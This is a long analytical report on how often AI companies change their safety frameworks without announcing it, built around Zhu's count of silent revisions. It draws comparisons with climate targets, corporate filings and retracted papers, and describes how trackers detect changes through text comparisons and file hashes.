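The cases so far cannot show how common silent changes are, because critics and reporters tend to pick the most striking ones. In *Silent Revision* (September 2026, revised in November), Zhu set out to count every change. The main results cover 392 material changes in eight revisions for which the company published some account. The companies clearly identified about 36% of these changes, named the general subject of another 34% without saying how it had changed, and did not mention the remaining 30%.

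### How Zhu counted the changes

Zhu collected the public versions of the frameworks of all twelve companies that had published one, and whatever each company wrote about its revisions. Only the three early versions of Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework are missing. The collection has 52 entries: 43 framework files, including the nine that companies replaced without changing the label, and 9 companion documents. Fourteen of the files came from the Internet Archive. Zhu published a hash of each file, a digital fingerprint that lets anyone check that they have the identical document.

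Five companies had published only one labelled version, so there was nothing to compare. The other seven had made 19 revisions between them, and Zhu traced 12 of those revisions commitment by commitment. xAI made four of the 12 and gave no account of them. That left eight revisions by six companies.

For each revision, the comparison had four steps:

1. List the commitments in the old version. A sentence counts if its subject is the company, or someone acting for it, and it promises, plans or permits an action or describes a standing practice. Definitions, descriptions of risks and reports of past tests do not count.
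2. Look for each commitment's counterpart in the new version, which is the passage that deals with the same matter, even if it has moved or has new wording. Record whether the company retained, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. Then list the new commitments that have no counterpart in the old text.
3. Decide whether each change is material or only rewording.
4. Read the company's account of the revision, and nothing else, and decide whether it identifies the change.

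This produced 710 rows, each with the old wording, the new wording and any matching passage from the company's account. An Anthropic employee posted a long defence of the company's version 3.0 in a personal capacity. It did not count as part of the company's account, although interested readers could learn a great deal from it.

Zhu then calculated the silent revision rate in two ways:

$$\text{strict rate} = \frac{\text{silent changes} + \text{partially announced changes}}{\text{all material changes}}$$

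$$\text{lenient rate} = \frac{\text{silent changes}}{\text{all material changes}}$$

The strict rate is the share of changes that a reader could not have understood from the company's account. The lenient rate is the share that a reader of the account had no reason to look for. The strict rate minus the lenient rate is the share that the company partially announced.

### Google DeepMind's version 3.0 as an example

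Google DeepMind describes its September 2025 revision in a blog post, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). The post describes updates under three headings, on harmful manipulation, misaligned models and risk assessment, but has no list of changes.

Zhu found 32 material changes in that revision and sorted them as follows:

| How the post treated the change | Number of changes |
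|---|---|
| Announced | 8 |
| Partially announced | 11 |
| Silent | 13 |
| Total | 32 |

The strict rate is therefore (13 + 11) / 32 = 0.75, and the lenient rate is 13 / 32 = 0.41.

Readers can easily learn about some changes from the post. Flynn and colleagues wrote plainly that the framework had a new Critical Capability Level for harmful manipulation, and explained what kind of model would reach it. The looser threshold for AI research is one of the 11 partially announced changes. Flynn and colleagues did not mention that Google DeepMind had deleted a list of the evidence it would use to monitor models after release.

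The post fully identified none of the revision's 17 weakenings, so all eight changes it announced must be among the 15 commitments that Google DeepMind strengthened or added. A reader who treated the post as a summary would have learned of roughly half of the improvements and none of the weakenings.

The post has also changed, which matters to anyone repeating this exercise. In April 2026, Google DeepMind added a section on version 3.1, so the page now describes two revisions. It keeps the original date but notes the update.

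### The results for eight revisions

Across all eight revisions, Zhu's strict rate is 64% and the lenient rate is 30%. The table gives the rates for each revision with 95% confidence intervals, which are wide because some revisions contained only 20 or 30 material changes.

| Revision | Form of the account | Strict rate (range) | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0, October 2024 | List | 56% (45–66%) | 15% |
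| OpenAI beta to 2, April 2025 | List | 57% (42–71%) | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0, September 2025 | Prose | 75% (58–87%) | 41% |
| Microsoft 1 to its second version, February 2026 | List | 86% (65–95%) | 62% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0, February 2026 | Prose | 67% (57–76%) | 31% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2, April 2026 | List | 67% (56–76%) | 42% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1, April 2026 | List | 48% (31–66%) | 11% |
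| Naver 2024 to 2.0, July 2026 | Prose | 71% (51–85%) | 25% |

Only one company, in one revision, clearly identified more than half of what it had changed. Anthropic's two revisions and Meta's one account for over 60% of all the changes, but they do not determine the overall result. Averaging the eight rates with equal weight for each revision gives 66% and 31%.

Leaving out xAI makes the industry look somewhat better than it is. Zhu gives xAI no rate because the company publishes no account to check for omissions. But xAI told readers nothing about nearly 90 material changes. If those counted as undisclosed, the strict rate would rise to about 71%.

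How much readers could learn also seems to depend on the kind of commitment. They had the best chance of learning about changes to what a company tests for, where the strict rate was 46%, and the worst chance with changes to governance (who reviews the evidence and who decides), where it was 78%. For thresholds, the two rates were 60% and 18%, since companies usually mentioned that something had changed but often didn't explain what. Zhu did not test whether the differences between categories could be due to chance, and some categories are small.

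The rates also depend on how finely the text is divided. A general sentence in an announcement may cover one broad change well but miss two of its three parts, so splitting commitments into smaller pieces tends to raise the rate. In the first version of the study, when the strict rate was 67%, Zhu also grouped the changes into 99 sections. The rate by section was either 49% or 66%, depending on how sections were counted when the company had disclosed only some of their changes. The lower figure may be more useful to someone who wants to know which parts of a document to reread. The rate for individual commitments is more useful to someone who relies on a single promise, such as an outside tester whose access the company has guaranteed.

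### Do lists work better than prose?

The table offers only weak evidence that companies that list their changes disclose more of them than companies that describe their revisions in prose. The strict rates average 63% for the five lists and 71% for the three prose accounts. The average lenient rates are almost the same, at 31% for the lists and 32% for the prose accounts.

Zhu tested how often chance would produce a gap as large as the one in the strict result. Of the 56 ways to label three of the eight revisions as the prose ones, about one in eight produces a gap that large (p = 0.13). The same test gave p = 0.07 in the first version of the study, which Zhu called suggestive. Zhu now reports that the difference did not hold up after re-coding.

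Google DeepMind's rate improved from 75% to 48% when it switched from a prose announcement to a bulleted list. But version 3.1 also weakened far fewer commitments than version 3.0, so the company had fewer weakened commitments to leave out. Microsoft also published a list, but it had the highest rate of all because its list had six items and Zhu found 21 material changes.

A longer account does not appear to help either. In the original coding, the rank correlation between an account's word count and its strict rate was only −0.17. The correlation with the number of separate items was stronger, at −0.58, which fits the idea that a list helps if it has an entry for each change. With only eight revisions, a correlation of that size could easily be chance.

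### What a redline does and does not tell a reader

Anthropic has published redlines for five of its eight revisions. Zhu assigns these five a silent revision rate of zero, since a redline shows every edit, and leaves them out of the overall figures. Zhu concedes that this is partly circular, because readers of a redline still have to work out which edits matter.

Zhu traced one redlined revision, the move from version 3.0 to 3.1 in April 2026, and found five material changes. On its website, Anthropic described "two minor updates", which it said did not significantly change the substance, and some smaller edits for style and clarity. Readers who relied on that note would have expected less than Zhu found. They could find every change in the redline, but only by reading the whole policy carefully.

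Part of the gap may come from different standards. Anthropic presented its new definition of the AI research threshold as a clarification of what it had always meant. Under Zhu's rules, narrowing what a threshold can mean is likely to count as a material change, even if the company's intent stayed the same. This seems a sensible rule, because outsiders have only the text to go on.

Readers most needed a redline for version 3.0, but it came without one. Anthropic may have reasonably judged that a redline of a near-total rewrite would be unreadable. But as a result, the zeros come from revisions that had less to disclose.

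### Are three quarters of the changes weakenings?

Zhu reports that 75% of material changes across all 12 traced revisions, including xAI's, weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. The percentage covers only changes to existing commitments, not the 173 new ones that companies added.

If additions are included, roughly 230 of about 480 material changes (48%) were weakenings. Zhu does not report this percentage, which is calculated from Zhu's counts.

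The numbers are useful for different questions. Companies usually loosen an existing promise when they edit it, which matters to anyone who relied on that promise. Judging whether frameworks are getting weaker overall also requires counting the additions, because new commitments bind a company in ways it was not bound before. In the original coding, Meta's new framework alone accounted for 57 additions.

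Counting changes cannot settle the second question, because a count gives every change the same weight. Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause regardless of competitors counted as one weakening or a few, and a new commitment to publish a routine report could offset it in the count. The data also do not show whether the new commitments are as demanding as the existing ones. Finding out would require judging each commitment.

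The 75% also includes 54 mixed changes, which loosen a commitment in one respect and tighten it in another. Counting all 54 as strengthenings instead would be just as one-sided, but weakenings would still make up about 57% of the changes to existing commitments. Weakenings are therefore the majority under either count, though the size of that majority depends on how the mixed changes are classified.

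### Are weakenings less visible?

On the strict rate, companies failed to identify 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient rate, Zhu could not distinguish weakenings from strengthenings. Companies were about as likely to leave out a strengthening entirely as a weakening, but when they mentioned a change, they were more likely to describe it clearly if it was a strengthening.

The coding rules probably contribute to this asymmetry. If a company names a specific group of commitments and says whether it strengthened or weakened them, Zhu counts every change in the stated direction as announced and every change in the opposite direction as partially announced. For example, if a company says it has strengthened its security requirements when it has tightened four and loosened two, the four count as announced and the two as only partially announced. A company that describes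 everything it does as an improvement would therefore show the asymmetry even if it never chose which changes to mention.

Readers of such an account would still learn about the four tightened rules and be misled about the other two, so the result is not an artefact. But the gap between 70% and 52% measures the tone of the accounts as well as their coverage. It is also weaker evidence of selective omission than it first appears, since selective omission should appear in the lenient rate too.

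### How reliable is the coding?

Almost everything in the study depends on judgements about wording, and language models made most of them first. A system built on Anthropic's Claude models went through the frameworks and produced the 710 rows. Zhu then reviewed 244 rows individually and accepted the other 466 after checking a sample of 45 and changing one. Zhu also verified that the quotations were accurate, but accurate quotations can still be mislabelled.

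For the revised version, language models coded the material again in three independent runs. At least one run disagreed with the existing codes on 249 rows, about a third of the total. Zhu re-examined all of those rows and compared the results with another round of coding that was blind to the earlier answers.

The effect on the two rates was very different:

| Version of the codes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
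|---|---|---|
| Before the re-examination | 67% | 53% |
| After it | 64% | 30% |

The large drop in the lenient rate came mainly from more than 80 changes that moved from silent to partially announced. The rate fell from 50% to 15% for Anthropic's first revision and from 48% to 11% for Google DeepMind's version 3.1. Coders mostly agree on whether a company made a change clear, but they find it much harder to agree on whether a vague sentence refers to that change at all. The claim that companies leave nearly two thirds of changes unclear is therefore much more reliable than any claim about how many they omit completely.

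The agreement scores support the same conclusion. Zhu uses Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. When coders judged how a company had announced a change, alpha was about 0.85 across all rows, but many of those rows required no difficult choice. Where coders had to choose between "announced", "partially announced" and "silent", alpha was between 0.60 and 0.71. Researchers usually want at least 0.8 and treat about 0.67 as the minimum for tentative conclusions.

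It can be hard to decide whether a company announced a change. In version 3.0, Anthropic dropped a commitment to delete a model's weights if it could not secure them adequately. Its announcement explained that the company was adopting more realistic unilateral commitments, but did not mention deleting weights. In the first version of the study, Zhu cited this as a change the announcement did not identify. After the re-examination, Zhu counted it as announced, reasoning that the post had described the whole class of commitments and the direction they were moving. Both readings are defensible, but a reader who cared specifically about the deletion of weights would probably prefer the first.

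Zhu had conflicts of interest, having designed the rules and made the final decisions while holding the hypothesis that companies disclose too little. However, the corrections mostly went against that hypothesis, with 99 of the re-examined rows moving towards fuller disclosure and 7 moving away from it.

The other conflict is that Anthropic made the models and is one of the companies under study. Its strict rates of 56% and 67% are near the middle of the table, and the re-coding helped Google DeepMind's version 3.1 about as much as it helped Anthropic's first revision. Neither fact suggests favouritism. But models from the same family may make the same mistakes, so agreement among three runs is less reassuring than it would be among three people. Independent human coding of even a sample of the rows would be a better test.

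Zhu acknowledges that nobody can say whether 64% is high compared with other industries, because no one has measured the same thing for safety policies in aviation, banking or medicine. The closest precedent, a study of more than a million privacy policies, tracked how the policies changed but did not check the changes against what the companies had told their users.

### What another assessment found

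In a 2025 assessment, Stelling and colleagues scored the strength of each framework from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria. Firm promises scored higher than wording such as "we may consider". One researcher proposed each score and others reviewed it. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. They deliberately set a high standard, drawn from industries such as nuclear power and aviation that have managed serious risks for decades.

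Revisions were a side issue for Stelling and colleagues, who had to lower some scores when xAI and Google DeepMind published new versions during the scoring. xAI had replaced "would" with "may" in several places and no longer promised to notify law enforcement immediately in an emergency. Google DeepMind lost marks in five areas, including how it defines its thresholds and who oversees its decisions. The team found no clear justification for the weaker wording at either company.

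This supports Zhu's findings on the same two companies, but not fully independently. Zhu used several of the team's examples to calibrate the coding rules, so the two studies were bound to agree on those examples.

Stelling and colleagues and Zhu differ on Anthropic's version 3.0. Stelling and colleagues compare it favourably with the other revisions because Anthropic published extensive reasoning for giving up its pause commitment. They take this as proof that companies can revise their frameworks more openly. In Zhu's data, the same revision has a strict rate of 67%, slightly worse than average. Both are right about what they measured. A reader given a long, candid explanation of one change could easily believe that it covered all the changes.

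Stelling and colleagues also give a reason not to read too much into a change of wording. A company might tighten its internal procedures while simplifying the public document, or keep an impressive document and ignore it. They add that a framework can serve as a working document, through which a company learns to manage new risks, or as a set of promises to outsiders. Frequent edits and flexible wording suit a working document but undermine promises. They judge that the current frameworks fit better as working documents.

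xAI provides examples of how text and practice can come apart. According to Stelling and colleagues, the company released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, the usual report on a model's tests and limits, although its framework committed it to sharing test results. xAI's draft framework had also set specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. In August, xAI published the final version of the framework without those thresholds. Comparing the two texts is enough to find the deletion, but only the test results reveal that a released model had already passed the deleted limits.

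## Do revisions get less attention than launches?

Revisions probably get less attention than launches on average, though nobody appears to have measured this for AI commitments. The public can also learn about a change from sources other than the company. Journalists sometimes find changes that the company never mentioned, though they also sometimes ignore ones it announced.

The attention gap is the difference between the public attention a commitment gets at launch and the attention its later weakening gets. To estimate it, one has to separate the chance that outsiders notice a weakening at all, *p*, from the average attention a weakening gets once they have noticed it, *A*. Expected attention is the product of the two:

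$$\text{expected attention} = p \times A$$

In an invented example, ten AI companies each launch a pledge, and each launch gets 40 news stories. All ten later weaken their pledges. Outsiders notice only two of these changes, but those two get 60 stories each because reporters find a broken promise more newsworthy than a new one. So *p* is 0.2, *A* is 60, and the expected attention for a weakening is 12 stories, 28 fewer than for a launch. But someone who looked only at the two known cases would conclude that weakenings get 20 more stories than launches.

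### The nearest existing measurements

Zhu measured what companies tell their readers. This affects *p*, because outsiders have to find silent changes themselves, but the silent revision rate doesn't measure public attention. On the strict standard, companies identified weakenings less often than strengthenings in seven of the eight revisions.

Other researchers have checked whether companies keep their promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scores companies' public conduct against the 2023 commitments. It also describes an earlier check by MIT Technology Review, which contacted the seven original signatories on the first anniversary and received replies from six.

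The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, used companies' own reports to assess an accord on deceptive AI content in elections. It recalls that the signatories "received positive attention for promising to act" and that it praised them too. This supports the idea that companies get credit at launch, but the Center did not count the coverage or compare it with later coverage.

### How a launch attracts coverage

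Two pledges from late 2026 were launched in ways that almost guarantee news stories. At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a four-point plan for independent audits and stronger internal controls. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the signing followed a roundtable with President Trump, who then appeared before reporters with the companies' chief executives. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but the White House announced no way of enforcing it.

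The Dumfries House Principles followed in December. King Charles had invited AI developers and others to a meeting at Dumfries House in Scotland. About two months of negotiation produced ten principles, drafted by the Ditchley Foundation. The signatories included Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft. The King gave a speech at Buckingham Palace, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind spoke about keeping humans in control. LaCasse writes in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that it is unclear whether the principles are binding.

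Reporters will cover an event attended by a president or a king whatever the document contains. At these launches they also got a short text to summarise and quotations from famous people. To write about an edited PDF, a reporter needs a copy of the old version, has to work out which differences matter, and has to interest an editor in a story that could depend on a single word, such as "may". The company may also decline to comment.

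A new launch can also compete for attention with news about an older pledge. LaCasse reports in the second half of the article on the Dumfries House Principles that the White House's AI task force and the developers had agreed on deadlines for the September commitments. The task force expects internal safety teams and partnerships with outside evaluators by 31 December, and internal controls and independent review committees by 31 January 2027. These dates make the September pledge much easier to check, but the headline was about the Dumfries House Principles. Semafor did cover the deadlines separately.

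### Three well-known revisions

A good comparison would count the stories in a fixed list of major outlets during the week after each launch and each revision. No such count seems to exist. A web search finds stories and forum threads with dates, but these give only a minimum amount of coverage for each event and cannot show that an event got none. They still show that a revision can be bigger news than a launch.

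OpenAI's ban on military uses seems to have drawn little notice while it was in force. The Information wrote that the ban's deletion also "mostly went unnoticed until The Intercept uncovered it". The Intercept's story then drew 52 comments in a thread on Slashdot, a technology forum. The deletion probably made the ban better known than it had been while in force.

News outlets covered both the launch and the deletion of Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance. CBS News was among those that covered the launch in 2018. Bloomberg and the Washington Post reported the deletion the same day, and Fortune ran a story from the news agency AFP the next morning. But the number of stories can exaggerate how many people noticed the change independently. For example, Love, Solon and Alba (2025) reported the deletion for Bloomberg in *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*, and the Boston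 Globe also carried their story. A count should therefore separate original reporting from reprints.

Anthropic's version 3.0, which dropped the general promise to pause, is the clearest case of a weakened commitment that became major news. Anthropic released it on 24 February 2026, according to GovAI. Semafor led its report with the dropped pledge, and by the next morning readers were commenting on Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026).

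This revision was much like a launch. An Anthropic executive explained it to TIME, as did Chris Painter of METR, who had reviewed an early draft. Painter said Anthropic "believes it needs to shift into triage mode with its safety plans". Anthropic publicised the change itself, so *p* was close to 1. The coverage shows how large *A* can be for a famous promise, but it tells us little about what happens when a company doesn't announce a revision.

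Even a careful count of news stories about these cases would have problems. AI gets far more coverage in 2026 than it did in 2018, so 20 stories now are a smaller share of AI coverage. Dividing by the number of AI stories published that week would help, but the result would also depend on which week was chosen. Outsiders took about three months to publicise OpenAI's new mission statement after Sam Altman signed the tax return, so a count for the week of the signature would have found no stories. Starting with the first news story instead would leave out the delay.

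### The edits nobody found

All three revisions are known because the company publicised them or because someone noticed that words were missing. This comparison therefore leaves out any weakening that nobody has found, and counting more stories about the known cases does not remove that selection effect.

Zhu largely avoids this problem by counting every change in a document. Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment and OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion made headlines, but nobody seems to have checked how many of the other changes on Zhu's list journalists reported. Meta's unannounced deletion of the words "match or" would have been especially easy to miss. The list is also incomplete, because it covers only frameworks and only the versions that survive.

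The known cases probably also got more attention than the unnoticed ones would have got if someone had found them. Reporters watch famous companies more closely, and they are more likely to publish a story about weapons than one about the membership of an advisory group. Suppose the eight unnoticed weakenings in the invented example were dull and would have got five stories each. If all ten weakenings had been found, the average would be (2 × 60 + 8 × 5) / 10 = 16 stories, compared with 60 for the known cases alone.

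Outsiders can draw attention to quiet changes by collecting them in a report. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's index led to a Texas Public Radio segment, *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), which reported that leading companies had "quietly backed away from some safety protocols". The index had a publication date and grades that were easy to report, so it could attract coverage as a launch does. But a single segment about four companies leaves little time for any one change.

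### Climate targets that disappeared

The closest parallel comes from corporate climate promises. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, followed 1,041 companies that had set targets to cut their emissions by 2020. They used the companies' reports to CDP, a large database of climate disclosures, then looked for news coverage. They counted a target as "disappeared" if a company stopped reporting on it without having met it.

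| What happened to the target | Companies | Companies whose outcome got news coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Achieved | 633 | 48 |
| Failed | 88 | 3 |
| Disappeared | 320 | 0 |

By comparison, 89 companies received news coverage when they announced their targets. That is only about 9% of the sample, so most launches went unreported too. But if disappearances had attracted coverage at the same rate, about 27 of the 320 would have made the news, and none did.

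In 2017, Finnair announced that it would cut the intensity of its emissions by about 17% from 2013 levels by 2020. In 2020, its financial statements did not mention that target and gave two new ones for 2025 and 2045, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). That article cites the research by Jiang and colleagues and appeared a few months after it, so the news story followed a systematic study, as it did with the AI index.

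Jiang and colleagues also found that media sentiment and environmental ratings improved after companies announced their targets, but they found no significant penalties for companies that failed to meet them. Three failures made the news, at FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear, and each company had acknowledged its failure in its own sustainability report. Around the time of the articles, shares in Kraft Heinz did about 6% worse than expected, and shares in FedEx about 4% worse. Three cases are weak evidence, but Jiang and colleagues reasonably worry that the public may punish candid companies more than those that hide their failures. Anthropic may have had a similar experience in February 2026, when it explained its decision at length and got critical headlines.

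Attention at launch can also be negative. In *Corporate Emissions Target Announcements* (2025), the same three researchers examined 2,417 announcements and found that share prices tended to fall in response, especially when the company's disclosures were more credible.

The parallel with AI is close because companies in both fields write and publicise their own voluntary promises. But revising a framework changes the promise itself, whereas missing a target means failing to keep it. Companies had replaced some of the disappeared targets with more ambitious ones, so not all were retreats. Among companies with disappeared targets for absolute emissions, 63% would have missed them. The main difference is that journalists follow the leading AI companies much more closely than most of the 1,041 companies in the sample. Someone is therefore probably more likely to notice an AI revision, and the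 figure of zero should not be applied to AI.

### Changes that investors missed

Investors have a financial reason to notice when a company changes the wording of its reports, and they can look up earlier reports in a public archive. *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2018) tested whether they notice such changes. It compared the annual and quarterly reports that American companies filed from 1995 to 2014 with the same companies' reports from a year earlier, and scored how similar the texts were. It then calculated the return from buying shares in the companies whose reports had changed least and betting against those whose reports had changed most.

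This strategy would have beaten standard benchmarks by up to 7% a year, and by more than 22% when based only on changes to the section on risks. On average, share prices did not react when the reports came out but moved over the following months as the underlying news emerged. Cohen and colleagues conclude that investors had overlooked the changes, most of which were negative in tone.

The paper's main example is Baxter, a medical products company. In its annual report of February 2010, Baxter warned that one of its infusion pumps might lead to "substantial additional charges, including significant asset impairments". A year earlier, it had mentioned only "additional charges". The share price did not move. About two months later, the New York Times reported first that regulators were tightening the rules for such pumps, and then that Baxter was recalling its own. The shares fell by more than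 20% in the two weeks around those articles.

Cohen and colleagues also obtained records of who downloaded which reports from the regulator's website. The delayed effect on prices was weaker when more investors had downloaded the previous year's report along with the new one. Investors also had less trouble with changes when the text made the comparison explicit, with phrases such as "compared to last year". This suggests that publishing a redline, or at least keeping old versions online, would help readers notice changes to AI frameworks. The download records are not proof, because the investors who downloaded both reports may have been more careful in other ways.

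*Lazy Prices* is evidence that *p* can be low even for public documents with a professional readership. It is less informative about *A*, because share prices measure how investors react, not how much the public hears. Investors also have a better excuse for missing a change, since the average annual report has about 44,000 words and there are thousands of companies to follow. Only twelve AI companies had published safety frameworks when Zhu collected them.

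The method would not transfer well to safety commitments either. One of the scores that Cohen and colleagues used, cosine similarity, compares how often each word appears in two texts and gives 1 if the counts match exactly. In their example, adding "worldwide" to "We expect demand to increase" gives 0.91. Replacing "will" with "may" in the invented promise from earlier, "Before each release, we will have an outside laboratory test the model," gives 0.92. Removing the obligation therefore counts as a slightly smaller change than adding a harmless word.

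### Retracted papers

When a journal retracts a scientific paper, it normally publishes a notice, so researchers can compare how much attention the paper and the notice each get. *Media and social media attention to retracted articles according to Altmetric* (Serghiou, Marton and Ioannidis, 2021) did this for 3,097 papers, using a score from the company Altmetric that combines news and social media mentions. The paper scored higher than its retraction notice in 1,056 cases and lower in 1,016.

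Among the 168 most popular papers, however, the paper outscored the notice in 156 cases. Part of this difference is a statistical effect. When researchers select papers for unusually high initial attention, a later event will usually get less attention, whatever it is. Studying only famous deletions of AI promises creates the opposite bias, because it selects cases with unusually high attention at the end.

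*Can news and social media attention reduce the influence of problematic research?* (Zheng, Fu and colleagues, 2025) counts mentions of 15,461 retracted papers before and after each retraction, so *p* and *A* can be estimated separately. The last two columns below are calculated from its totals.

| Where | Papers mentioned before retraction | Papers mentioned after | Mentions per mentioned paper, before | Mentions per mentioned paper, after |
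|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 4.5% | 3.8% | 15.5 | 8.5 |
| Blogs | 7.0% | 12.1% | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| X (Twitter) | 29.3% | 20.9% | 63.6 | 35.8 |

Papers were only slightly less likely to be mentioned in the news after retraction, but the number of news mentions per paper fell by almost half, so most of the gap came from *A*. Blogs were more likely to mention a paper after its retraction than before, perhaps because some specialise in reporting retractions. The figures probably understate later attention somewhat, because Altmetric's data ended in November 2022 and some retractions came after that. Mentions after a retraction also may not be about the retraction.

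For AI commitments, *p* is likely to matter more. Zheng and colleagues included only papers with a retraction notice, so in every case the journal had publicly announced the change. An AI company that silently edits a framework gives no such notice.

A correction may also come too late to reach the people who heard the original claim. Peng, Romero and Horvát (2022), in *Dynamics of cross-platform attention to retracted papers*, matched 3,851 retracted papers with 19,255 similar unretracted papers. In the month before retraction, 93.6% of the retracted papers received no mentions. Retraction did not make attention to the findings fade faster, because hardly any attention was left by then.

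The retracted papers did get more mentions than the matched ones in the six months after retraction, mostly about the retraction itself. But someone who read about the original finding and then stopped following the subject could easily go on believing it. Similarly, people who heard about an AI pledge at its launch may think it still stands after the company has weakened it.

How well known the original was also matters. *Retraction Models and Data* (2026) tests a prediction that news of a retraction spreads better when the finding was already widely known, and reports that highly cited papers lose significantly more citations after retraction. This is compatible with the results of Serghiou and colleagues, because the retraction of a famous paper can get more attention than that of an obscure one and still get much less than the paper did. A similar effect may explain why Anthropic's pause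 made headlines while most edits to frameworks did not.

A retraction also usually means that something was wrong with the paper, while a revised commitment may be a sensible adaptation, so journalists have less reason to report every revision.

### How to measure the gap

Researchers could avoid the selection effect by choosing commitments before anyone knows which ones companies will weaken. The White House commitment and the Dumfries House Principles are good candidates because they are recent. Researchers could save the texts now, along with the pages where each company describes how it will carry them out, and count the launch stories in a fixed list of outlets. Each month, they could compare the current versions with the saved ones and count the stories about every material change, recording a zero for any change that got no stories.

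For older commitments, Zhu's collection already has dated versions of the frameworks, so only the news counts are missing. *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?* (2025) offers a workable way to handle late discoveries. It counts attention within a 12-month window around each retraction and adjusts for factors such as the year of publication and the reason for the retraction. A similar study of AI commitments would need to adjust for the size of the company and the subject of the promise. It would also need to record whether the company announced each change or outsiders found it, so that the two groups could be compared.

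## How do trackers and journalists find an unannounced change?

Finding an unannounced change requires two dated copies of the same text and someone with time to read the differences. Software now makes most of the copies, but people still have to read the differences, and few do. A change can therefore remain unnoticed in a public archive for more than a year.

### From a list of pages to a published finding

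A tracker starts with a list of pages to watch. Open Terms Archive's *Main concepts* explains how this works in the project's free software, which anyone can run. For each document, a contributor writes a short file giving the service's name, the web address and which part of the page contains the terms. The software visits the address several times a day and saves a snapshot.

The software then extracts the terms from the page, leaving out menus, footers and cookie banners, along with any adverts, pictures or internal links among the terms. It also filters out details that change all the time, such as tracking codes in links. If the remaining text differs from the last saved version, the software saves it as a new version. It keeps the original snapshots too, so if a contributor selected the wrong part of a page, someone can correct the file and extract the text again.

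A comparison usually marks the old wording with a minus sign and the new wording with a plus sign. This one shows the start of a sentence that Microsoft changed in its safety framework in February 2026:

```
- Every six months, we will have an explicit discussion
+ At least every twelve months, we will have an explicit discussion
```

Many of the differences that software finds are in a page's layout, not its policy. *Change record CA-C-004933* (2026), from the commercial tracker ConductAtlas, describes a one-sentence change to the usage policy of the French developer Mistral AI on 8 September. Mistral had removed the word "Copy" from the language menu at the top of the page. *Change record CA-C-003243* (2026) logs a similar change in June to the header of OpenAI's usage policies. ConductAtlas rated both changes as low in severity and neutral for users, which seems right.

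A program would flag both the missing "Copy" and Microsoft's longer interval as one-sentence edits. A person has to work out what each sentence required the company to do and whether the edit changed that. Zhu's six tests for a material change are one way to make this judgement consistently.

The next step is to confirm the change with a copy that someone else saved, because a tracker can save a page badly and a company can dispute the result. Researchers usually use the Internet Archive, a nonprofit library whose Wayback Machine keeps dated copies of web pages. Archived copies also help date an edit. Google's pledge on weapons was still online on Thursday, 30 January 2025, and gone by the following Tuesday, so Google removed it within those five days. A tracker that checks twice a day can narrow the period to about 12 hours. Zhu used other people's trackers to find possible versions of safety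 frameworks, but never as the only evidence that a version existed.

Reporters then ask the company about the change. The answer can change the story, as when Jack Clark said that Anthropic still stood by the White House commitments it had removed from its website. A first answer may also be incomplete. Gallagher says the Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations for a much-improved version of Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode. A spokesperson replied that the mode ran on an older model, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group followed up, the spokesperson added that Google had also run additional evaluations. A week later, Google released a new model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on it all along.

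The last step is to publish the finding, ideally with both wordings and links to the saved copies so that readers can check it.

### How a hash exposes a replaced file

Trackers can easily detect a same-label re-upload, in which a company replaces a file but keeps its version number, by comparing the hashes of the old and new files. A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file's contents. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing even one character gives a completely different one. Zhu used SHA-256, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible hashes, so two different files are extremely unlikely to share one by accident.

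To check a framework, a researcher downloads it, calculates its hash and compares that with the hash of an earlier copy. If the version number is the same but the hash is different, the company has replaced the file. Zhu's list of documents has two entries for the first version of Meta's framework:

| | First file | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Version number | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Date of the version | 3 February 2025 | 3 February 2025 |
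| Start of the hash | 9fa301d | 8f88ef3 |
| Models covered | Those that match or exceed the most advanced capabilities | Only those that exceed them |

The first two rows have the same label, but the files' hashes differ, so a reader who relied on the label would wrongly assume the files were identical.

A hash does not show what changed or whether the change matters. The same list has three hashes for Google DeepMind's version 2.0, though the company made only minor corrections. Researchers have to compare the texts to distinguish these corrections from Meta's edits, so they need to keep the old file as well as its hash. Hashes are also less useful for live web pages, where a tracking code that differs on each visit would change the hash every time.

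### Who keeps watch

The Midas Project's Watchtower is the tracker most directly concerned with quiet revisions. It logs edits to AI companies' policy documents, including edits the companies did not announce, and cases where the group believes a company broke its own rules. *Announcing The Midas Project* (Johnston, 2024) introduced the group as a new organisation that would use public advocacy to push AI companies to govern themselves better. The group calls itself a watchdog nonprofit, and its stated aims include countering "corporate propaganda". Because it campaigns against some of the companies it monitors, readers should check its interpretations against the earlier and later versions of each document.

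Open Terms Archive has the most regular schedule. Its generative AI collection covers 56 documents from 12 services, and a server in Bremen, Germany, has checked them twice a day since 11 November 2025. The collection is meant to show how AI companies regulate the use of their products, so it is better suited to usage policies than to safety frameworks.

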